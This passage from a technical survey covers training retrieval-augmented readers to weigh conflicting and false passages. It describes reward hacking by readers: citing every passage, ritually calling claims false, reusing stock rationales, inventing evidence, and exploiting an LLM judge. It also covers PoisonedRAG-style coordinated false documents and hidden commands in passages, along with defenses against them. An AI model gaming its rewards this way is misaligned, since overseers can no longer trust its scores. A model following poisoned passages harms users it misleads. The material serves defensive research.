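*CTRL-RAG* (2026) describes a common citation reward, the share of supporting passages that the response cites. A reader model can earn the full reward by citing every passage. RAG-RL's penalty prevents this, and Zhang and colleagues count at most 20 cited pages for the same reason.

Rewarding criticism creates the opposite problem. If the reader earns credit for each false passage it rejects, it can raise its score by finding fault with everything. Because SelectBench's matching rules excuse a phrase followed by "false", they would also accept a ritual version, in which the reader writes that word after every claim in its reasoning and then gives whatever answer it likes. A better score subtracts wrongful rejections:

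$$J=\frac{\text{false passages rejected}}{\text{false passages}}-\frac{\text{true passages rejected}}{\text{true passages}}$$

A reader that rejects only passages 2 and 4 scores 1. A reader that rejects all four passages, or accepts all four, scores 0. When every passage in an example is true, the first fraction is undefined, so these examples need a separate penalty for rejections.

A copied rationale is harder to detect. A criticism such as "This passage names no source and conflicts with the others" fits many false passages, so a reader can learn to attach it to any passage it suspects for other reasons. The developer can test for this by changing the passage so that the criticism no longer applies, for instance by adding a source, and checking whether the reader still repeats it. *SOAR* (2026) rewards a model when the source it declares matches its evidence. This helps establish where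 the evidence came from, but the model can still give a stock reason while declaring a matching source.

The reader model may also make up evidence. *SEEDS* (2026) guards against this by treating text as a retrieved document only if the search tool inserted it. Veri-R1 withholds its formatting reward when a model writes its own search results.

Judging whether a reason is sound usually requires another language model, and that judge can accept reasons that are fluent but unsound. Even a low error rate matters in training. If the judge wrongly accepts 5 percent of bad reasons, and all eight responses in a group have bad reasons, there is a 34 percent chance that it accepts at least one. If it accepts exactly one, that response's advantage is 2.65. GRPO then reinforces whatever features led the judge to accept that response, and the judge's error rate rises as the reader learns to produce more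 of them.

A check made before training can therefore overstate the judge's reliability. Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human assessments of 164 rubrics and found that it was right 95.1 percent of the time. But the responses came from a model that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, so it had not been rewarded for exploiting the judge's mistakes. They separately found that the model could satisfy rubrics with facts unrelated to its answer, so they required each fact to connect to the answer. Without that requirement, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5 to 15.1 percent.

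Zhao and colleagues trained a small reward model to grade responses from 1 to 7 on how well they cite sources and handle conflicts between them, and used $(\text{grade}-1)/6$ as the only reward for Qwen3-8B. To check the result, they had a separate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade responses from before and after training, and the average rose from 2.83 to 4.19. This makes it less likely that Qwen3-8B only learned the reward model's quirks, although the same style of writing may fool both graders. For some questions, Zhao and colleagues also know the highest grade that an honest response can earn. For example, when all the supporting pages derive from one origin, no honest response can score above 3, so a higher grade must mean that the judge made a mistake or that Qwen3-8B has learned to misrepresent its sources.

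On some questions, such as the footbridge one, the model should earn no credit for its reasons. It cannot check the passage, so rewarding a well-argued rejection would teach it to invent an argument.

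## Learning from agreement among passages, and coordinated false documents

A model that never learned when a footbridge opened can still compare passages about it. If a local newspaper, a council report and a visitor's diary all give 1931, the year is probably right. Comparison is often necessary because web sources can conflict. Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, collected 1,814 real questions with an average of 9.58 web paragraphs each, and 57.2 percent of the questions had explicit contradictions among their paragraphs. But one person can write three passages, and a model that only counts passages will treat them as three independent sources.

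### Why training rewards following the majority

Suppose every training example has five passages that answer the question, four true and one false. A model that always gives the most common answer gets every example right. No other rule can earn a lower loss or a higher reward, so training doesn't push the model to use the knowledge in its weights or examine the passages' content beyond their answers. The model would also get a perfect score for rejecting false passages on a test set with the same proportions.

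When an attacker supplies four of the five passages, the same reader answers incorrectly every time. The study that introduced Knowledgeable-R1, which trains a reader on its own closed-book answers, does not show how the effect of one false passage in five differs from that of four in five.

Adding examples with false majorities solves only part of the problem. The reader again learns only a base rate, how often the majority was right, for questions it can't judge in any other way. If false majorities are as common as true ones in training, it learns to ignore how many passages agree. Three separate accounts of the footbridge could then no longer outweigh one mistaken account.

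A better design would tie the number of agreeing passages to where they came from. The false majorities would be rewordings of a single false passage, and most of the true majorities would be passages written by different people. Some true majorities would also have to be rewordings, or the reader would learn that reworded text is false. This mixture would reward the reader for giving weight to agreement only when the passages look independent.

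### PoisonedRAG and early defenses

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) made the coordinated attack widely known. Its attacker cannot change the reader or the search software but can add documents to the collection being searched. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then writes several passages that each support that answer and resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved. Systems of the time often gave the reader only about five passages, so a handful of false ones could make up the majority. That was usually enough to produce the attacker's answer, even when the collection held millions of legitimate documents.

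RobustRAG, another 2024 method, has the reader answer from each passage separately, then builds a final answer from keywords that enough of those answers share. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) tested it by hiding a command in one of ten passages. When the command was in the top-ranked passage, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 66.6 to 31.2 percent without a defense, but only from 60.4 to 57.6 percent with RobustRAG. Voting therefore protected well against one bad passage in ten, but it lowered accuracy by about 6 points when there was no attack.

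Voting gives much less protection once bad passages outnumber good ones. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built collections from nine sources and varied how many were mostly false. On Natural Questions, Llama-3-8B with RobustRAG answered 67.6 percent of questions correctly with one mostly false source and 20.1 percent with seven. Without retrieval, the model scored 25.3 percent.

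### How much several passages count

A formula from statistics gives a rough idea of how much dependent passages are worth. Let *n* be the number of passages and *c* the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of passages is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

The formula comes from averaging measurements. Averaging *n* independent measurements divides the variance by *n*, but if the measurements are correlated, it divides the variance by only $n_{\text{eff}}$. The result is approximate here because a passage that names a year is not quite a measurement.

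| Average correlation (c) | Effective number of 5 passages | Effective number of 20 passages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of passages never exceeds 1/*c*, however many there are. If the reader discounts near-copies correctly, an attacker gains almost nothing by adding them.

In one case of the earlier Opera House calculation, each independent passage multiplied the odds of its year by four. Suppose five near-copies give 1959 and two independent passages give 1973. A reader that treats all seven as independent multiplies the odds of 1959 over 1973 by $4^5/4^2$, or 64. If the five copies have a correlation of 0.9, they count as 1.1 independent passages, and the evidence favors 1973 by about 3.5 to 1.

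*c* is unknown to the reader, and five passages may agree either because they are copies or because they come from independent, honest sources. Shared mistakes across many questions can reveal copying, because independent sources seldom make the same ones. A reader given only the passages for one question has no record of earlier mistakes to compare.

### Models that count repeated text

Some models respond to repetition even when the prompt makes it obvious that there is only one source. Schuster tested this in *Whose Facts Win?* on 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using 7,440 pairs of tables. The tables described fictional people, buildings and other things, so the models could not have learned the facts in training. The two tables in a pair differed in one detail; for example, one might give Sarah Kim's birth date as 15 October 1986 and the other as 14 August 1987.

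Each model chose between the two values, with and without invented sources named above the tables. Its preference for a source was the change in the probability of that source's answer when the names were added. For example, if naming a civil registry raised the probability of the 1986 date from 50 to 70 percent, the preference was 20 percentage points. Every prompt appeared with the tables in both orders, so a tendency to choose the first table could not produce a preference.

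With one table per source, the preference for governments and newspapers over individuals and social media held fully in 11 of the 13 models. Schuster then set one government table against social media accounts in three arrangements:

- Two different users gave the same details in two separate tables. This shifted preferences by 33.9 points on average, and all 13 models now favored the users.
- One user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30.0 points, and every model except Llama-3.1-70B favored the repeated table.
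- The names of two users appeared above a single table. The shift was only 6.2 points, and the models kept their preference for the government.

A second table from the same user adds no evidence, but it affected the models nearly as much as a table from another user. Naming another user without repeating the text had little effect. The models were therefore responding mostly to the amount of text, when they should have responded to the number of independent sources.

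Instructing models to identify the sources behind each option and assess their credibility reduced the effect but in most cases did not restore the original preferences.

### Training a model to ignore repetition

The training experiment in *Whose Facts Win?* used only Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest of the 13 models. Each example had two versions of a prompt, one with two conflicting tables and one that repeated either table. A frozen copy of the model supplied the target probabilities. Training adjusted a LoRA adapter to minimize the effect of the repeated table on the answer, while keeping answers to prompts without repetition close to the frozen copy's.

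The training set had 1,275 examples, with 225 more for validation, and its sources were newspapers and private individuals. The test set had 7,223 pairs of tables about other fictional subjects, with government and social media sources that had not appeared in training. The main results come from using the adapter together with the instruction to consider credibility.

In the version published in July 2026, Schuster reports that the method reduced repetition bias by up to 79.2 percent and kept at least 72.5 percent of the original preferences. An earlier preprint gave 99.8 and 88.8 percent. The 99.8 percent figure is slightly higher than the preprint's own measurements support, because the bias fell from 45.7 points to 1.0, a reduction of 97.8 percent.

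This is good evidence that a short training run can make a small model much less sensitive to repeated text, and that the effect carries over to kinds of sources not used in the training. It is weaker evidence about retrieval, because the repeated tables were identical, while copies on the web are usually reworded. According to the study, removing duplicates would have worked as well in this setting. The model also had to choose one of two answers, with no chance to reason first and no option to answer "unsure".

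Because the subjects are fictional, neither table is true, so the experiment cannot show whether the trained model would be right more often. Keeping the original preferences is desirable only if they were sensible. Training also reduced the difference between the model's responses to two users with separate tables and to two users named above one table. That is an improvement if one user copied the other, but if they reported independently, the model may now give too little weight to real corroboration.

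### What the text reveals about copying

Passages may share an origin if they have the same unusual phrase, mention the same minor details in the same order, or name a common source. In the Opera House example, passage 4 cites the city's tourism office, so if passage 2 came from that office's website, the two count as one source.

Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared facts. Two careful writers will independently spell Jørn Utzon's name correctly, but if two passages misspell it the same way, one probably copied the other.

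These signs also appear in honest text, because newspapers reprint agency reports and websites reuse encyclopedia articles. The collections that Hwang and colleagues built are an extreme case, because GPT-4o-mini produced the true documents for each question by paraphrasing retrieved Wikipedia text nine times. A reader that rejected every paraphrase would reject these true documents. It should instead count copied passages as fewer independent sources, without trusting the original less.

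A careful attacker can remove most of these signs. The attacker can have a language model rewrite one false passage in five styles, give each version its own author, date and minor details, and publish the versions on different sites. TrustRAG, a 2025 defense, groups passages by a numerical representation of their meaning and removes suspicious groups. Shen and colleagues object that this method assumes the false passages form a separate group, even though an attacker would try to make them resemble honest ones.

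Varying the details across forged documents makes copying less obvious, but it also gives the reader more claims to check. Records of when a site first appeared or who owns it are often better evidence of a common origin than the text itself. Without such records, five consistent forgeries with varied details can look just like five independent reports.

### Estimating reliability by cross-checking sources

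A system can also measure agreement before the reader writes its final answer, without changing the reader's weights. Hwang and colleagues' method, RA-RAG (Reliability-Aware RAG), compares sources over many questions. It therefore creates the trust scores that nobody supplied:

1. It gives every source a weight of 1.
2. A language model answers a set of test questions from each source separately, and a weighted vote decides the answer to each question.
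3. The method estimates a source's reliability, *w*, as the share of its answers that match the vote's result, leaving out questions for which the source has no relevant document.
4. It sets the source's new weight to $Nw-1$, where *N* is the number of sources, and repeats the vote until the weights settle.

With nine sources, a source that matches the vote 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 7.1. A source that matches it 10 percent of the time gets −0.1, so its support counts slightly against an answer.

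Hwang and colleagues used 200 questions to estimate the weights and 1,400 to test them. Good sources were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 10 percent. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions, in percent.

| Bad sources out of nine | All passages in one prompt | Equal vote | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 |
| 3 | 50.3 | 68.6 | 71.7 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 |
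| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 |

With seven bad sources and two good ones, RA-RAG did as well as a vote that used the sources' true reliabilities. It could find the good sources from agreement because the bad sources' answers were not coordinated. The benchmark chose each of their false answers at random from nine wrong answers.

Each source had relevant documents for 60 percent of the questions. With two good sources and seven bad ones, the right answer would receive an average of 1.5 votes per question, while each wrong answer would receive about 0.4. If all seven bad sources agreed on one wrong answer, that answer would receive about 3.8 votes. It would win on most questions in the first round, when all weights are equal, so the method would rate the bad sources as reliable and reinforce the mistake in later rounds.

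RA-RAG is thus best suited to a fixed set of sources that err independently. In a small test on real sources, it checked claims by two politicians and a social media account against Google News results. Its estimates of their reliability were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, close to the 0.17, 0.61 and 0.74 from fact-checks. A website that appears for the first time has no record to assess, and Hwang and colleagues note that a reliable account could be hacked after the method has rated it.

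For each question, the system can consult sources from most to least reliable and stop after four have given relevant answers. With 1,000 sources, this reduced the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to 8.7, while accuracy with GPT-4o-mini fell only from 78.0 to 76.8 percent.

### Finding the largest group that agrees

ReliabilityRAG needs no history. For each question, the reader answers from every passage separately, and the system discards passages that produce "I don't know". A small model then checks each pair of remaining answers for a contradiction. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked search results. Only the passages in the chosen set go into the final prompt.

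In the Opera House example, the system would discard passage 3, which is about the design competition. Passage 1 contradicts passages 2 and 4, which agree with each other, so passages 2 and 4 form the largest consistent set. The final prompt would therefore contain only the false year. A high search rank for passage 1 would not help, because rank only breaks ties.

Shen and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half of the passages are false, the chosen set contains exactly the true ones. If the checker sometimes makes mistakes and at most one-fifth of the passages are attacked, the chance that a false passage enters the chosen set shrinks exponentially as the number of passages grows, provided the error rates are low enough. With *m* true passages, the checker must wrongly report a contradiction between two of them less than $\mu/m$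 of the time, for some constant $\mu$ below 0.5. For eight true passages, the rate must be below 6.25 percent, and the limit falls as true passages are added.

The checker they used is right about 91 percent of the time on a standard test and 70 percent on a deliberately difficult one, so it may not meet the conditions, although short answers such as years should be easier to compare. Simulations were more encouraging. With a false-alarm rate of 5 percent and a missed-contradiction rate of 20 or 40 percent, false passages rarely entered the chosen set until more than about 3 of 10 passages, or 7 of 20, were false.

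Both the proof and the simulations assume that the checker's errors on different pairs are independent. This assumption is doubtful for the same reason copied passages are not independent evidence. If eight true passages all give 1973, the checker makes almost the same comparison eight times when it tests a false answer, so if it misses one contradiction, it will likely miss the others.

The test with one hidden command among ten passages also included runs without an attack, and in those ReliabilityRAG lost less accuracy than RobustRAG. GPT-4o-mini scored 66.0 percent on Natural Questions without an attack, 59.6 percent with the command in the top passage, and 65.4 percent with it in the last. The section on imitation of trustworthy sources covers a harder test, in which attackers know the defense.

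For larger numbers of passages, the system draws small random samples that favor high-ranked passages, answers from each sample, and looks for the largest consistent set of answers. Shen and colleagues report decent accuracy with 50 passages even when 40 percent were malicious, but they placed the malicious passages at the bottom of the ranking. With their default weights, the last 20 of 50 passages together have under 4 percent of the total chance of selection, so the malicious passages had much less influence than their 40 percent share suggests.

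### Letting passages argue

Both voting and the contradiction graph have trouble with questions that have more than one right answer. In the Michael Jordan example, one passage gives the professor's birth year and others give the basketball player's. A method that keeps only the largest consistent group would probably discard the passage about the professor.

Wang and colleagues, who created that example, designed MADAM-RAG to keep such answers. It assigns each passage to a separate copy of the language model, called an agent, which answers from that passage alone. Another copy, the aggregator, summarizes the answers and gives its reasons. The agents then see the summary and may revise their answers, for up to three rounds. Because each passage has its own agent, a valid answer found in only one passage is less likely to be overlooked when several passages support a different answer.

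MADAM-RAG's test set, RAMDocs, has 500 questions. Each has an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 passages, including up to two false passages and up to two irrelevant or low-quality ones. A response counts as correct only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. Compared with putting all the passages in one prompt, MADAM-RAG raised accuracy from 32.6 to 34.4 percent with Llama-3.3-70B, from 20.6 to 26.4 percent with Qwen2.5-72B, and from 25.0 to 28.0 percent with GPT-4o-mini. The gain for Llama is small enough that it could be due to chance.

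The gains were larger on FaithEval, where each question has one right answer and the passages conflict. Llama's accuracy rose from 27.3 percent with a single prompt to 43.1 percent with MADAM-RAG. One round of separate answers and a summary added 10.5 points, and further debate added 5.3. With five passages, one round takes 6 model calls and three full rounds take 18, so stopping after the first would give a developer about two-thirds of the gain with a third of the calls.

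Debate is still vulnerable to false majorities. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used questions with two valid answers, each supported by one passage, and increased the number of passages supporting a single false answer from one to three. Accuracy fell by 46 percent for both the single prompt and AstuteRAG, a method that groups consistent passages and selects the most reliable group. MADAM-RAG remained the most accurate of the three, but its accuracy also fell. Three agents argued for the same false answer, and the debate gave the aggregator no new information about whether their passages had a common author. The agents are also copies of one model with the same memory, so their agreement about which passage is more plausible is little more evidence than one agent's judgment.

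## Checking that the model still accepts correct evidence it did not know

Most of the training methods so far reward a reader for resisting false passages, and a reader can get better at that by relying less on every passage. To check for this, a developer sorts the test questions into the same four groups as the training examples.

| Memory | Passage | What a wrong answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The passage or the training confused the reader |
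| Right | Wrong | The passage misled the reader |
| Wrong | Right | The reader refused a correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Little, because the reader had no source for the right answer |

Resistance questions are those where the model's memory is right and the passage is wrong. Correction questions are those where the memory is wrong and the passage is right. Overcorrection is a fall in accuracy on correction questions.

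Correction questions are decisive because they are the only ones on which a reader model loses points for ignoring its passages, and the developer added retrieval to answer them.

Overall accuracy with true passages is a poor measure of whether a model accepts correct evidence it did not know, because it also counts questions the model could already answer. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to rely on its memory or the passage, whichever was right. They call their goal situated faithfulness, meaning that the model answers correctly whether or not the passage is correct. Their formal definition separates questions the model would get wrong without the passage from those it already knew, but their results combine the two. Llama-3-8B knew 69.7 percent of the TriviaQA answers, so it could have ignored every true passage there and still scored 69.7 percent.

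### Finding facts the reader does not know

Obscure facts, such as the opening year of the footbridge, are the easiest to collect. The developer keeps the ones that the reader never gets right in repeated closed-book tests, because one wrong answer doesn't prove that the reader doesn't know the fact. Knowledgeable-R1 correctly answered 11.9 percent of the single-fact questions on which the untrained model's memory and the passage were both wrong. The reader must have partly known some of these answers, or guessed them. Partial knowledge and guessing can also produce right answers on correction questions, which would hide some of the overcorrection.

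Events after the training cutoff (the date the model's training text ends) also suit this check. The model can't have learned about them, but accepting a passage about them is fairly easy because the model usually has no conflicting answer. *MRAG* (2024), a study of time-sensitive questions, found that relevant passages corrected many of Llama-3.1-8B's errors.

Revised facts are harder because the model has learned the old answer well. A model whose training text ended in 2024 has learned that Joe Biden is head of state of the United States, and a passage from 2025 contradicts this. To the model, this true passage looks much like ConFiQA's false ones. Revised facts may also expose a weakness that exists before any training to discount unreliable sources. *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024) suggests that capable models may lack confidence in correct memories yet persist in incorrect ones.

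Every revised fact in the test needs a matching false update with the same date and style. Otherwise, a model could score perfectly by accepting every recent passage. The prompt should also include the current date and the date of each passage, because without them the model has little basis for judging whether what it learned in training is out of date. The questions may not work for the next model, which may have learned the revised facts in training.

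### The trade-off in Knowledgeable-R1

*Resisting Contextual Interference* sorts its results for Qwen2.5-7B in this way. The table compares its method, Knowledgeable-R1, with GRPO on the same training data. The multi-step figures are for ConFiQA's MC set. (The original table labels these columns MR, but the figures match the MC results elsewhere in the paper.) All figures are percentages.

| Memory | Passage | Multi-step, GRPO | Multi-step, Knowledgeable-R1 | Single-fact, GRPO | Single-fact, Knowledgeable-R1 |
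|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 93.15 | 95.21 | 97.28 | 97.83 |
| Right | Wrong | 46.50 | 79.62 | 62.50 | 66.00 |
| Wrong | Right | 72.20 | 69.06 | 72.04 | 73.05 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10.42 | 22.62 | 8.59 | 11.93 |

On multi-step questions, Knowledgeable-R1 gained 33.12 points where only memory was right and lost 3.14 where only the passage was right. Whether that is a good trade depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs. Let *s* be the share of conflicts in which memory is right, and count only these two kinds. The method gives more right answers than GRPO if

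$$33.12\,s > 3.14\,(1-s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad s > \frac{3.14}{36.26} \approx 0.09$$

If both kinds of error are equally bad, it therefore does more good than harm when memory is right in more than about 9 percent of conflicts. If refusing a correction did three times as much harm as believing a false passage, the threshold would be 22 percent.

The 9 percent threshold is imprecise because it depends on a loss of 14 of 446 questions, judging from the percentages, which could be chance. If the true loss were 9 points, near the upper end of the plausible range, the threshold would again be about 22 percent. A developer needs roughly 1,900 correction questions to detect a 3-point loss reliably.

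No such loss appears on single-fact questions, where accuracy rose by 1 point on correction questions and by 3.5 points on resistance questions. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the method probably changed little here. If they are real, the method helps whatever the mix of conflicts.

Knowledgeable-R1 raised the model's accuracy on the multi-step correction questions to 69.06 percent, from 59.6 percent before training (calculated from the other published results). It overcorrected in the sense that accuracy rose less than it did with GRPO, which a comparison with the untrained model alone would not have shown.

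The versions of the method with parts removed show how the price of resistance rises.

| Version | Resistance questions | Correction questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.50 | 72.20 |
| No adaptive coefficient | 52.23 | 72.65 |
| No global advantage for passage answers | 66.88 | 71.75 |
| No training on closed-book answers | 75.80 | 69.06 |
| Full method | 79.62 | 69.06 |
| No local advantage for passage answers | 82.80 | 66.82 |

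The version without the global advantage gained 20 points of resistance over GRPO and lost only half a point on corrections. The full method gains a further 12.7 points of resistance but loses another 2.7 on corrections. Removing the local advantage from the full method adds another 3.2 points of resistance and lowers corrections by 2.2, which is worthwhile only if the model's memory is right in more than 41 percent of conflicts. Each row comes from one training run, so these differences are approximate, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn to reject the easiest false passages first.

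The loss can be much larger for a small model. With the method, Qwen2.5-3B scored 10.8 points lower than with GRPO when the MC contexts were true and 13.5 points higher when they were false. The method would therefore raise its average score only if more than 44 percent of all passages were false, compared with about 10 percent for the 7B model.

### Newsrooms and settled facts

*Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often a model's memory is right when it conflicts with retrieved text, under fairly realistic conditions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received 1,000 questions from four existing datasets, with ten passages from Google Search for each question. Its memory conflicted with the retrieved text on 19.2 percent of the questions. Memory was right in 47.4 percent of those conflicts, and the retrieved text was right in the other 52.6 percent.

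The table applies the multi-step gain and loss to this sample and to two invented cases. One is a newsroom whose readers ask mostly about the past week, so the model's memory is right in only 2 percent of conflicts. In the other, users ask about settled facts such as the opening of the Sydney Opera House.

| Setting | Conflicts in which memory is right | Change in right answers per 100 conflicts |
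|---|---|---|
| Newsroom | 2% | −2.4 |
| Google Search sample | 47.4% | +14.0 |
| Settled facts | 80% | +25.9 |

The middle row combines one model's memory with another model's training. A 7-billion-parameter model would probably be right less often than Claude was, but 47 percent is still far above the threshold.

This table probably understates the newsroom's loss, because it assumes that the reader would reject news no more often than it rejected ConFiQA's true contexts. Stale memories may be harder to override. Huang and colleagues' results allow a rough check on six sets of questions. The table compares Llama-3-8B under a plain prompt to use the passage with the same model after preference training to weigh the passage against its memory. The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of all passages that must be false for the trained model to outperform the prompted one.

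| Question set | Right from memory | With true passages | With false passages | False passages needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 76.7 | 89.8 to 87.5 | 9.7 to 71.6 | 4% |
| TriviaQA | 69.7 | 96.0 to 85.3 | 12.0 to 61.0 | 18% |
| PopQA | 43.0 | 98.3 to 89.3 | 14.3 to 42.7 | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 42.7 | 87.3 to 76.3 | 12.0 to 36.0 | 31% |
| FreshQA | 32.7 | 91.3 to 70.0 | 2.7 to 29.3 | 44% |
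| ClashEval | 19.3 | 88.0 to 86.3 | 10.7 to 13.3 | 40% |

The worse the model's memory, the more common false passages must be for the training to be worthwhile. On RedditQA, which has multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and false passages from real Reddit posts, the training is worthwhile even if only one passage in twenty is false. FreshQA, which has time-sensitive questions, is the closest to a newsroom, and there the plain prompt is better unless nearly half of the passages are false. Part of this difference may come from the training data, which included RedditQA but not FreshQA. As in BrPr's pilot study with a single true document, the FreshQA loss appeared before any training, as soon as the prompt asked the model to consult its memory.

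### The case for always following the passage

Context-DPO, by Bi and colleagues, takes the view that if retrieval exists to correct memory, a reader should not use its memory to overrule a passage at all. The paper calls this goal context-faithfulness and recommends training for it as a standard part of preparing a language model.

The argument for following documents over the model's memory is strongest when someone has already checked the documents. A company that gives a model its current travel policy wants answers from that policy, even if the model has learned a more common rule elsewhere. If a document causes a wrong answer, an employee can find the document and correct it. An error from the model's memory is harder to trace and may recur unpredictably. The model also cannot identify which of its memories are out of date, so its confidence is of limited use in deciding when to overrule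 a document.

Bi and colleagues also found that newer and larger models followed passages less often. On ConFiQA's single-fact questions, Llama-2-7B gave the passage's answer 61.5 percent of the time, Llama-3-8B 35.8 percent and GPT-4o 12.1 percent. If this trend also held for true passages, retrieval would become less useful as models improved.

Their training reversed it with little apparent loss of memory. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that the models answered without passages, changed by about 2 points or less. The effect also carried over to instructions in a separate test, where the prompt gives revised facts and asks questions that depend on them. Qwen2-7B's accuracy on that test with one worked example rose from 61.0 to 74.4 percent. On Natural Questions with swapped answers, Qwen2-7B gave the passage's answer 54.8 percent of the time before training and 92.5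 percent after, although the better of two prompts achieved 87.0 percent without training.

But all of these ConFiQA passages are false, so the test contains no correction questions. GPT-4o's low score mostly shows that it rejected false claims, such as a President Komšić of the United States, which is what a user would want from a web search. The score doesn't show that GPT-4o would reject a true report of an election. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not extensively tested Context-DPO in ordinary retrieval. Their approach seems suited to a collection that someone maintains and checks, but not to the open web, where it would train the model to repeat whatever an attacker had written.

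Situated faithfulness assumes the opposite, that the model can often tell whether its own knowledge or the retrieved evidence is right. Relying on this assumption worked well for Llama-3-8B on RedditQA but poorly on FreshQA.

### Rewarding dependence on the evidence

A related fault is that a model trained only to give right answers can guess from memory, then search just to confirm the guess. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with CIPO, a method that gives credit to steps that depend on what the search returned.

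After each search, CIPO takes the next step that the model wrote and calculates its probability twice. One calculation is ordinary. In the other, the method masks the retrieved text, which stays in the input but can't influence the step directly. If the step *a* has *m* tokens, the score is

$$s=\frac{1}{m}\Big[\log P(a\mid \text{text visible})-\log P(a\mid \text{text masked})\Big]$$

If the tokens of a step have a typical probability of 0.6 when the text is visible and 0.3 when it is masked, the step scores log 2, or about 0.69. A step that the model would have written without seeing the text scores about 0. CIPO combines these scores with a reward for the final answer, and no one has to label the evidence.

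The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model judged how often the reasoning relied on evidence that supports the answer and how often it relied on evidence that does not help. The last column averages F1 over seven sets of questions.

| Reward | Relied on supporting evidence | Relied on irrelevant evidence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer only | 21.9 | 11.3 | 37.2 |
| Dependence on evidence only | 48.5 | 28.9 | 43.0 |
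| Both | 60.7 | 9.1 | 50.4 |

Rewarding dependence alone made the model use more evidence of every kind, including irrelevant text, but adding the answer reward made it selective. The improvement in F1 is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the figures in the first row are identical to those Guo and colleagues list for an earlier system, Search-R1. In their separate comparison of training algorithms, GRPO scored 42.9, while the best earlier method they tested scored 45.7.

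CIPO should counteract the habit of ignoring passages, but Guo and colleagues did not test it with deliberately false ones. If a passage dates the Opera House to 1959 and the model's next step repeats that year, the step scores well because it depends heavily on the passage, and only the reward for the final answer discourages the error. A step that silently ignores the passage and relies on the model's memory of 1973 scores near 0. But CIPO can reward a reasoned rejection, such as "this passage gives 1959, but that is when construction began", because that step also depends on the passage.

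Knowledgeable-R1 uses nearly the same measurement as CIPO for the opposite purpose. Before division by length, CIPO's score, averaged over the steps a model might write, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here measures how much the retrieved text changes the model's predictions. On false contexts, the KL divergence between answers with and without the context was 169 for Knowledgeable-R1 and 214 for GRPO, and the paper counts the lower value as a success. The two approaches can both be right, because a good model relies on true passages and not on false ones. A developer checking for overcorrection should therefore measure this reliance separately on true and false passages. If it falls by the same proportion on both, training has only made the model rely less on retrieved text overall.

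### Remedies

Training on balanced data is the best-supported remedy. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B only on misleading hints, and its accuracy with correct hints collapsed. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that training on balanced pairs restored a model's acceptance of corrections. Training on a wider variety of questions also seems to help. When Huang and colleagues trained on TriviaQA alone instead of on four question sets, overall accuracy on FreshQA fell from 53.4 to 43.7 percent, while accuracy on TriviaQA barely changed. The FreshQA figures combine results for true and false passages, so they don't show how much of the fall was overcorrection.

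Balancing true and false contexts in training doesn't remove the trade-off. Half of Knowledgeable-R1's training contexts were true, but it still did slightly worse than GRPO on multi-step corrections. Reducing the share of false contexts isn't a simple fix either. When only 1 percent were false, Knowledgeable-R1 scored 1.5 points below GRPO with true MR contexts and 3.0 points above it with false ones, so it would do better overall only if more than a third of all passages were false. With 25 percent false contexts in training, that threshold was 11 percent. A developer should probably include more false passages in training than the model will receive in use, then test it on a realistic mix to decide whether it is worth using.

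Changing the loss weights is easier because it needs no new data. Doubling Knowledgeable-R1's weight on passage answers removed its deficit with true MC contexts, and the doubled weight is better than the default unless more than about 35 percent of the passages are false. Few collections contain that many false passages, so the doubled weight is a sensible starting point, although the threshold comes from one model and one set of questions.

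Abstaining, or declining to answer, is useful when the reader can't tell which side is right. A reader that always followed the retrieved text in the Google Search sample's conflicts would be right 52.6 percent of the time. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, that is barely better than abstaining, and if a wrong answer does twice as much harm, abstaining is clearly better. However, a reader that abstains on every conflict never accepts a correction. The test should therefore count abstentions separately from wrong answers and report both for correction questions.

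Astute RAG, the method that Wang and colleagues tested alongside their Google Search study, has the model write down what it remembers and lets it state that it has nothing reliable to add. On questions the model knows it can't answer, no remembered answer then competes with the passages. With Claude and Gemini models, Astute RAG was the only retrieval method they tested that did at least as well as answering without retrieval when every passage was unhelpful. It requires a model that recognizes the gaps in its memory. In the Knowledgeable-R1 comparison, Qwen2.5-7B with Astute RAG answered 77.6 percent of single-fact questions correctly with true contexts, up from 74.4 with a plain prompt, but only 10.3 percent with false ones, down from 11.3.

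The model can also report the conflict. For the footbridge, its answer might give both 1931, from a local history, and 1937, from its training data with no identifiable source. The user then sees the correction even if the model gives it little weight, and can check the passage. Reporting every conflict in the Google Search sample would add a notice to about one answer in five, so the model should probably report a conflict only when the difference matters to the question.

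The wording a model uses to reject a source needs care. After Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B, it rejected a false passage about a mayor of Chicago by writing that the document "attempts to deceive". In a newsroom, the same habit would lead it to call an accurate report deceptive because the facts had changed since the model was trained.

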